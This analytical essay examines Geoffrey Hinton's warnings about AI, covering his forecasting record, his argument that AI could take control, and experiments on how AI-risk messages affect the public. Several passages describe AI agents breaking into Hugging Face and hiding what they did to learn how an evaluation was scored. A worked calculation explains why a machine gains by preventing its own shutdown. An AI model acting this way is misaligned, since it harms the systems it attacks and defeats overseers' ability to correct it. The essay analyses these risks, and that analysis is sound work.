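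Hinton differs from the typical prodigal in other ways. He did not turn against Google, and he did his most important research on an academic's salary, when few people wanted it. He was a prodigal only about the danger of AI, which he put off studying for years while other people worked on it. Farrell's complaint still fits his decade at Google fairly well, because by then he was well paid and the warnings were easy to find.

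One of Farrell's readers objected that she had reversed the parable's meaning, since its point is that the brother is wrong to be resentful. But the father in the parable assures the brother that everything the father owns is already the brother's, so the brother loses very little by the feast. Newspaper space is scarcer, and an editor who gives a page to Hinton cannot give the same page to Gebru.

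A harder problem for Farrell is that insiders who expect contempt when they leave have one more reason to stay and say nothing. She accepts that people need second chances, and her requests of converts are fairly modest. She asks them to read the existing research, sit at the back and listen, and pass some of their invitations to people who "paid the price". A newspaper could similarly report what a convert knows about a company or a technology and ask someone else how to fix it.

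Most of Farrell's argument is about who deserves attention, but she also claims that converts narrow the range of remedies because they offer "reassurance, not revolution". That may be true of executives who want to put the engineers back in charge, though not of Hinton, who wants governments to slow the whole industry down.

### Hinton's record as a forecaster

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has attacked Hinton's judgement rather than his character. "All of his predictions have been wrong," Huang said on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026, as Constantin reported. He also called Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity "not grounded on science".

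Hinton's best-known mistake was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, he said people should stop training them because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Ten years later, hospitals still need them. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

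The defence is partly fair, because software did become good at finding abnormalities in many kinds of scan. But his advice was about the whole profession, and radiologists also discuss cases with other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility for their conclusions. Cheaper analysis can also lead hospitals to order more scans. If medical schools had followed his advice, patients would now be waiting longer.

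He made the opposite mistake about AI as a whole in 2015, when he did not expect machines to surpass people before 2070, a date he later considered much too late. This was within about a year of his much too hasty prediction about one occupation. Together, the two errors suggest that people should put wide margins around any date he gives, including reassuringly late ones, rather than assume he has a steady bias towards alarm.

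Huang's "all" is false, since Hinton correctly predicted for decades that neural networks would work, when most of his colleagues disagreed. In May 2023 he told CNN that an AI that knew how to program would find ways around the restrictions people put on it. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That October, Hinton told the Guardian that people had recently dismissed the idea of rogue agents learning to talk to each other as science fiction, "and it's all happened".

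That success needs some qualification too, because on CNN he had been talking about machines much more intelligent than people, which those agents were not. Judging him by a few striking successes is also no fairer than judging him by his forecast about radiologists. A proper test would score every dated forecast he has made.

His most important estimate, the probability of human extinction, is almost impossible to score, because nobody would be left to score it if extinction happened, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. Someone who puts the risk at 15 per cent still expects people to survive. If they do, the outcome favours a forecaster who said 1 per cent by a ratio of only 0.99 to 0.85, or about 1.16.

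Hinton replied to Huang that he was pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. If you heard that a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus". He is right that an unlikely danger can be worth avoiding. But Huang had questioned the basis for the 10 per cent figure, and the analogy provides no basis for it. Hinton himself has called the figure "just gut". Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has no better scientific basis for his confidence that the danger is small.

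The comparison also leaves out what people would lose by forgoing AI, such as new medicines. Few people get to choose, since a handful of companies and governments are deciding for everyone. Huang partly accepted the practical point when he told Klein that laboratories should not release AI they cannot control.

Hinton's forecasting record is the objection most relevant to whether his warning is true. It should make people trust his predicted dates less. It is a much weaker reason to doubt his claim that nobody knows how to control a machine more intelligent than its makers, because that claim describes the current state of research and other experts can check it.

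### Where the expertise ends

Hinton's mistake about radiologists also shows that his expertise in neural networks did not extend to hospitals. People now often ask him about politics, economics or law, and he has admitted that he is "not an expert on how to do regulation".

Some researchers doubt that Hinton's expertise covers even the central question of how soon machines will surpass human intelligence. In May 2023 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell suggested on Twitter that people should ask cognitive scientists that question, because they know something about human intelligence. Hinton replied, "I am a cognitive scientist." His claim had some basis, since his first degree was in experimental psychology.

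Hinton gave a less convincing reply that week to Pedro Domingos, another computer scientist, who had said that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending civilisation was "baloney". Hinton wrote that most people had once thought the earth was flat, which any crank could say in defence of a theory. But he then asked what Domingos's plan was for stopping a much more intelligent machine from manipulating people into giving it control. That is a serious question whether or not the person asking it has ever trained a network.

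Hinton's expertise may help more with some parts of a risk estimate than with others. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover requires three steps: machines soon surpass people, those machines seek control, and people fail to stop them. Someone who gives these steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, gets an overall risk of 16 per cent, within Hinton's usual range. Someone else might agree about the first step but give the others 0.2 and 0.1, for an overall risk of 1.6 per cent. The tenfold difference comes entirely from the later steps. Knowing how networks learn helps most with the first step and somewhat with the second. On the third, people may learn more from security engineers or historians of arms control.

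Hinton sometimes mixes political opinions with his views on AI. In the Guardian interview in which he answered Huang, he called Donald Trump "a corrupt, senile felon" and said that the president's use of the word "superintelligence" showed he understood "almost nothing" about AI. Hinton is an expert on AI, but he speaks about Trump's character as a voter in another country, and readers who admire Trump may well stop listening to him on both subjects.

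The warning may be true even though his expertise is limited, but beyond a certain point his listeners should judge his arguments rather than rely on his prizes. The same goes for people who say that AI is safe. Andreessen is an expert on start-ups and Huang on chips, and neither can tell from that expertise what a superintelligent machine would do.

### Makers who warn and keep building

In May 2023 Hinton signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The more than 350 signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who were building the most advanced systems. Whittaker mocked the statement as technology leaders overpromising their product, according to the AI Now Institute, which she advises. A company that says its product could end the world is also telling customers and investors that it is extraordinarily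 powerful, but Hinton had no product to sell.

Andreessen's advice to watch people's actions is more useful here. By November 2026, when Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei had warned that AI might help people make biological weapons or might wipe out humanity. Kennedy reported that the company had yet to make a net profit and had committed to spending $1 trillion on infrastructure, but investors "piled in anyway". One investor, Paul Kedrosky, compared the mood to "the last plane out of Saigon", with people buying because they were afraid of what was coming. If fear of AI makes an AI company's shares more attractive, the company loses very little by warning of the dangers. Companies that sell shares also have a legal reason to mention dangers, because investors can sue over the ones they leave out.

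However, continuing to build AI does not prove that the heads of these companies are insincere. Someone who believed that a more reckless rival would otherwise build it first might both warn and build, but so might someone who was only advertising. Their conduct is better evidence of sincerity when it goes against their interests, as when a company delays a profitable system. Support for regulation is harder to interpret. Andreessen would say that large companies want rules to shut out smaller competitors, so the most persuasive case would be a company that backed a law restricting it more than anyone else.

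According to Kennedy, Hinton firmly supports slowing AI down and doubts Anthropic's argument that it must develop advanced AI before China does. He told her there was a "significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity, and that people were not working nearly hard enough on how to share the planet with a superintelligent machine.

Hinton made a similar argument in May 2023, when he told CNN that he had not signed the letter calling for a pause because, if people in America stopped, people in China would not. He was explaining why he thought a pause would fail, while Anthropic uses the rivalry to justify taking part in the race. A person can accept Hinton's argument and reject Anthropic's. But Hinton loses nothing by rejecting Anthropic's argument, whereas Amodei would have to give up much of his business.

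That independence makes Hinton's warning easier to interpret than a company's. But the companies know more, because they can study their most capable systems before anyone else sees them, and Hinton gave up that access when he left Google. The most useful warnings may therefore come from current employees who can describe what a particular system did. They also have the most to lose by speaking, as Gebru found in 2020.

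## Whether the personal story displaces the technical argument

Hinton's argument that AI could take over doesn't depend on how he feels about his career. He argues that digital copies of a network can pool what they learn, that systems with goals tend to form subgoals such as gaining control, and that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. The story of his regret could displace this argument because journalists might report the regret and leave out the reasoning, or readers who come across both might remember only the regret.

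### The technical argument

Hinton often starts by saying that identical networks can pool what they learn. He told PBS in May 2023 that 10,000 copies of one model could do this by exchanging trillions of bits a second, roughly ten billion times the rate people achieve by talking. At EmTech Digital that month, he compared the copies to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and notices patterns that a doctor who has seen 1,000 never could.

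Few researchers dispute the mechanism, since companies train large networks on thousands of chips in roughly this way. How much it achieves is less clear. Most of those trillions of bits are tiny adjustments to weights, not separate facts, and copies that read similar text learn many of the same things. A chatbot's weights also normally stay fixed while people use it, so it does not learn from each conversation as a doctor learns from each patient.

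When hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they cooperated by a much slower method. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that they had communicated in writing, as people do, through an unsanctioned message board. The incident is therefore weak evidence for Hinton's point about speed, though it suggests that agents can organise themselves without that speed.

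A capable machine might become dangerous because of its subgoals. Someone who wants to be in Rome tonight has to get to the airport first, and a machine also has to break its goal into smaller ones. At EmTech Digital, Hinton pointed out that evolution gave people goals they can't turn off, such as avoiding pain, while machines have no such goals. He feared that people would let machines choose their own subgoals, and that the machines would quickly learn that having more control helps with almost any goal.

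This is Hinton's version of instrumental convergence, and arithmetic shows why it applies to many goals. Suppose a machine has a 0.9 chance of finishing its task if nobody interferes, but there is a 0.2 chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If it can prevent anyone from switching it off, its chance rises to 0.9, a gain of 0.18. The calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or winning at chess. The gain is *pq*, where *p* is the chance of success without interference and *q* is the chance that someone would otherwise switch the machine off, so a machine gains most from preventing a shutdown when people are about to switch it off.

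The result changes if engineers can make obedience one of the machine's goals. If the penalty for resisting is more than 0.18 on the same scale, the machine will let people switch it off. LeCun thinks engineers can build in such limits, while Hinton thinks nobody yet knows how to do so reliably in a machine more intelligent than its makers.

Hinton gave a fuller version in a September 2026 interview with The Atlantic, which Ma (2026) reported for Fortune in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. He imagined asking an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent AI might decide that the best way was to get rid of people, but a really intelligent one would realise that people want less carbon dioxide so that they can live in a better world.

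More intelligence would remove one of the dangers, because the machine would understand what people meant. Language models may be especially good at this, since they learn from human writing. But a machine can understand what people want without caring about it, just as a con artist understands his victims. Hinton said of today's systems, "Their main concern is to achieve whatever goal you give them." He added that even a benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done".

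The Hugging Face attack is better evidence for this part of the argument. According to Ma, Hinton noted that the agents were instructed to work out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they also conspired to hide what they had done. METR found that they seemed to be motivated mainly by a desire to learn how the evaluation was scoring them. The attack can therefore be explained without supposing that they wanted power. They broke into another company's computers as a step towards doing well on a test, which is how Hinton expects harmful subgoals to arise. LeCun's reply that they did what OpenAI had asked is compatible with this, because a subgoal always serves some other goal. But learning how a test works is a much more limited aim than controlling the world.

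The last step in Hinton's argument is that people could not stop such a machine. His reason, which he gave in 2015 and repeated on CNN in 2023, is that the less intelligent rarely control the more intelligent. He expected machines to manipulate people as easily as a parent manages a two-year-old by offering a choice of peas or cauliflower. The child doesn't realise that it could refuse both. His favourite exception is a baby, who controls its mother by crying.

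This step is the weakest as it stands, because it rests on a loose analogy. Most of the examples compare species, and no species designed the one that came to dominate it. People choose how to train an AI system, can inspect its weights and can test it thousands of times before releasing it. The cleverest people are also seldom in charge, and governments imprison very clever criminals. Hinton could reply that people differ little in intelligence, and that police officers outnumber criminals but would not outnumber a machine that can copy itself.

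Evidence from 2026 partly supports both sides. Ma reported that OpenAI had disclosed further hacks by its agents, some of which happened after it had added safeguards following the Hugging Face attack. If companies struggle to contain today's agents, more capable ones will presumably be harder to contain. But people did discover what the agents had done, and each discovery gives engineers something to fix.

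Refuting other arguments about extinction does not necessarily refute Hinton's. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) critically re-examines two publications that present the destruction or obsolescence of humanity within a decade as almost certain. Both start from an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly makes itself more intelligent. Hinton's three-step argument would still hold if AI improved gradually, and he usually puts the danger at 10 to 20 per cent.

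### How a life story could crowd it out

The political scientist Shanto Iyengar distinguished two ways of reporting an issue. Episodic framing presents it through one person or event, and thematic framing presents it through general causes and evidence. In experiments described in *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), he showed people television news that included a report on a problem such as poverty. Some saw a report on national trends, while others saw one about particular people, such as a family that could not pay its heating bills. He then asked them to say in their own words what caused the problem and what could be done about it.

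People who had seen the national report more often blamed society or the government for poverty, while those who had seen the report about particular people more often blamed the poor. The effect varied between issues, and viewers mostly blamed society for unemployment whichever kind of report they saw.

A newspaper profile of Hinton is usually episodic. If it affects readers as Iyengar's reports affected viewers, they will think more about whether Hinton was careless and less about competition between companies or the lack of regulation. But the effect may not carry over to him, because the poor families in Iyengar's reports were examples of the problem, whereas Hinton is an expert describing one, and he often blames competition himself.

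Stories can also make people less critical. In 2000 the psychologists Melanie Green and Timothy Brock had people read a story about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl at a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs agreed with the story, for instance about restricting psychiatric patients' freedom. When asked to mark anything that rang false, the most absorbed readers marked the least. It made little difference whether the story was presented as fact or fiction. Green and Brock mostly measured absorption instead of controlling it, so people who already held such beliefs may have found the story more absorbing.

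If Hinton's story works in this way, it could persuade people of the danger while giving them little reason to examine the argument. They would agree with him without being able to say why a machine might seek control. Their agreement may not last, because they would have no answer to the next confident expert who tells them not to worry.

The story could also help the argument by reaching people who would never read a paper about instrumental convergence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 300 people read an article about Hinton's regret that includes his technical argument further down, and a tenth of them understand the argument. That is 30 people. If a purely technical article attracted only 40 readers and half of them understood it, the total would be 20. The personal article would do worse if fewer than about 7 per cent of its readers understood the argument, and it would teach nobody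 the argument if the journalist left it out. The story can therefore displace the argument for some readers without reducing the total number of people who understand it.

Hinton's standing has also helped the technical argument get a hearing among people who follow AI closely. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* notes that critics of AI safety researchers used to complain that few experts in modern machine learning agreed with the researchers. Hinton and Bengio made that complaint much harder to defend. But they had this effect because of their expertise, and it would have been as strong without their regret.

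A personal story may be better at getting attention than at changing opinions. In a 2008 experiment, the political scientist Kimberly Gross had people read a column against mandatory minimum prison sentences. The version about one prisoner stirred more emotion, but the version about sentencing in general was more persuasive.

### Hinton's answers and the headlines

Hinton's PBS interview for Christiane Amanpour's programme is a small check on whether regret was displacing his argument in May 2023. Hari Sreenivasan asked him 11 questions. The table sorts the answers by main subject and gives an approximate count of Hinton's words.

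| Kind of answer | Answers | Words | What Hinton talked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 4 | 1,090 | How digital networks learn, share knowledge and understand language |
| Policy | 5 | 1,050 | Fake videos, international agreement, who should work on control, the proposed pause |
| Personal | 1 | 170 | Why he left Google |
| Forecast | 1 | 160 | How uncertain the future is |

Mechanism and policy each took up more than 40 per cent of what he said. His personal answer took up about 7 per cent and dealt more with honesty and credibility than with his feelings, and neither man mentioned regret.

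But Hinton left out part of his argument. He explained how copies share what they learn, and spent longer on how chatbots understand language. He said superintelligent machines might take over, but he did not mention subgoals, explain why the machines would seek control, or argue that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Sreenivasan never asked him about these steps. A viewer could therefore have watched the whole interview, heard nothing about Hinton's conscience, and still not learned why he expected capable machines to be dangerous. Interviews leave out some of the argument simply because they are short and cover many subjects.

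The headlines that May were more personal. Of nine prominent ones, none mentioned policy and four were about regret, from Fortune, The Verge, Mind Matters and the Times podcast The Daily. Three, from The New York Times, Popular Science and AI Business, combined Hinton's departure with a general warning, and PBS called its own interview a warning of an "existential threat". Only the headline of Taylor (2023), *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ warns of ‘nightmare scenario’*, described a mechanism, Hinton's fear that AI would set itself objectives such as gaining power.

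Taylor's article appeared in Fortune the morning after the magazine's headline about Hinton's regret. It explained subgoals and the sharing of knowledge between copies. Further down, it reported that Hinton regretted his life's work, without the qualification "a part of him". One short news article therefore had room for the personal story and two of the three technical steps.

In September 2026 Fortune published an article centered on subgoals. Ma's headline quoted Hinton's warning that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", and the article introduced Hinton by his Nobel Prize and his nickname. By then journalists had a recent attack to report, which made an abstract argument much easier to present as news than in May 2023, when the latest news about the danger was that Hinton had left his job.

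A check this small can show only that regret does not always displace the argument, not how often it does. The nine headlines are not a random sample, and those about regret may be over-represented because people quote them so often. Comparing a headline of a dozen words with an interview in which Hinton spoke about 2,500 words is also slightly unfair. Someone else might sort the answers differently. Hinton's longest policy answer begins with a list of dangers, and moving it to the forecasts would raise their share from about 6 to 20 per cent without changing the personal share.

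### What experiments on AI warnings have found

Critics have mostly had a different worry, that talk of an AI takeover distracts people from the harms AI already does. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature* made this complaint in 2023. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, one expert remarked that popular books about superintelligence contain "wonderful stories", which make it easy to discuss, but that it is not necessarily the greatest risk. On this view, the technical argument is itself a vivid story that draws attention away from duller ones.

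Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about AI's existential risks, another read five about its present harms, and a third read five about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real articles in the style of The New York Times to keep the style the same across groups.

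Reading about existential risks raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. In the second study, their ratings of the severity of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple testing. In the third and largest study, the same ratings rose by 0.11, which could easily be chance. People in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

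This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or lost jobs. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether dangers compete for people's concern, and people can rate every danger as serious. Front-page space and parliamentary time are more limited, so dangers may still compete for those. Their study also compared one subject with another, so it does not show whether a personal story displaces a technical explanation of the same danger.

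The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce such risks, tested real news items in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication* (2023). 500 American and Dutch adults, in ten groups of 50, each read an article or watched a video. Before and afterwards, they estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. On average, 40 per cent of participants ranked AI higher than before among possible causes of extinction, or named it for the first time.

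The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after an alarming video can guess what the researchers hope to find. It is also hard to separate the effect of the speaker from that of the argument. One reader suggested that a CNN clip had worked especially well because it featured the physicist Stephen Hawking. Another replied that most of the clip was an interview with the author James Barrat, and that an article mainly about Hawking had produced unremarkable effects.

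The Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* reports a test of seven more items on 350 Americans that April. An article from The Economist raised awareness in 52 per cent of its readers, compared with about 30 per cent for two items from Fox News. The researchers suggested that people respond more to sources they trust, and that well-known speakers may have helped some of the items. But with only 50 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 19 points between two groups, and picking out the best and worst of seven makes a large gap even more likely. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to kill everyone, raised the average estimate of extinction by 11 percentage points, while another *Time* article raised it by about four. Trust in the source can't explain that difference, since both appeared in the same magazine.

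Awareness of the danger was rising anyway. Before seeing any of the items, about 7 per cent of participants in December 2022 named AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, and about 12 per cent did so in April 2023. The Existential Risk Observatory calls this growth of 178 per cent, but it is 78 per cent. The figure for Americans later reached 34 per cent, according to the Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, which tentatively attributes the rise to faster progress in AI and news of rogue systems. Participants need very little understanding to be counted as aware, because "robots" counts as naming AI, as the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* explains.

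National polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread concern too. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports a poll for the Associated Press in which 64 per cent held that view. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The story of the remorseful inventor has clearly not prevented people from worrying, but these figures do not measure whether people could give a reason for their worry.

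A public event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to testing the argument itself. Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that warns of extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. He then discussed it for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised objections, and took questions from the audience. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked people how likely AI was to cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

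The median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but this exaggerates the change because participants had to choose between broad ranges. The average rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 left them unchanged. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten who called themselves experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

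The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93 per cent already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Soares was also evaluating his own talk, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt that they ought to look persuaded. Still, the event suggests that an argument can sway willing listeners even when the speaker, like Soares, is not an inventor who regrets his invention, though newspaper readers rarely get an hour's discussion.

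Shorter arguments have much less effect. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes informal polls for the research group AI Impacts, in which about 570 Americans each read one of 11 short arguments. In the main poll, 20 per cent of people gave a higher probability of catastrophe after reading, and 15 per cent gave a lower one. The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control. Arguments close to Hinton's, that AI would be like a second species or would pursue its own goals, were less effective. People found one deliberately irrelevant argument, that AI would contribute to music, about as compelling as the rest, so many of them may not have been thinking very hard.

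Talking about extinction also seems to be a poor way to get people to act, whoever does it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Jobs and children did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in which extinction scored 14 on an index of willingness to act and environmental harm scored 100. If Hinton's argument has failed to produce a mass movement, stories about his regret are probably not the main reason.

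### Whether it matters who gives the warning

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies whether the person warning about AI regrets having built it. Most recent studies vary the danger or the wording. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* sets out a plan for the British trial to compare harms such as job losses and surveillance, and *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compares texts that do and do not describe AI in human terms. *Messages, frames and messengers* (2026), by a communications specialist, found nobody training trusted people from outside the field to talk to sceptical adults about AI.

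In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested whether the messenger matters, though their subject was AI's effect on the environment. They gave 2,142 Americans a positive or negative message from either a scientist or a journalist, or no message. On a scale from −100 to 100, the negative message lowered people's view of AI's environmental effect by 28 points when it came from a scientist and 30 when it came from a journalist. Of the many outcomes they measured, the messenger affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge.

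That is a reason to doubt that the speaker matters much once people have read the message. But neither messenger had invented anything or changed his mind, and readers of an article about energy use don't have to take anyone's word for something as strange as an AI takeover. The warnings in Field's survey of AI experts came from different writers, including Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Bill Joy, but each made a different argument, so comparing them cannot show whether the writer mattered. The AI Impacts polls did include an appeal to expert opinion, and it did worst of all. One commenter pointed out that this was likely because the text put the typical expert's estimate at around 5 per cent, lower than many participants' own. The commenter wanted to see what naming Hinton would do.

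A proper test would need four versions of one article: one with Hinton's regret, one with the technical argument, one with both, and one with neither. Researchers could then ask readers how worried they were, who should do something about the danger, and why a machine might seek control. If the regret displaces the argument, people who read both should explain the argument worse than people who read the argument alone. About 400 readers per version would be enough to detect a fairly small difference between two versions, a fifth of a standard deviation. To measure whether the story attracts readers, the researchers would also need to offer the articles to other people who were free to ignore them.

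The most suggestive evidence so far comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held with American conservatives and liberals in July and August 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced these warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and the future dangers no longer seemed implausible to them.

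The firm did not assign people to the scripts at random, and it also changed other parts of the script. The three executives were still building AI, which may have made them less believable than Hinton. But the account that worked better was still a story about a single event, which makes it episodic in Iyengar's sense. Its main characters were machines that had a goal, found a harmful way to pursue it and hid what they had done, so anyone who followed the story also understood most of Hinton's argument about subgoals.
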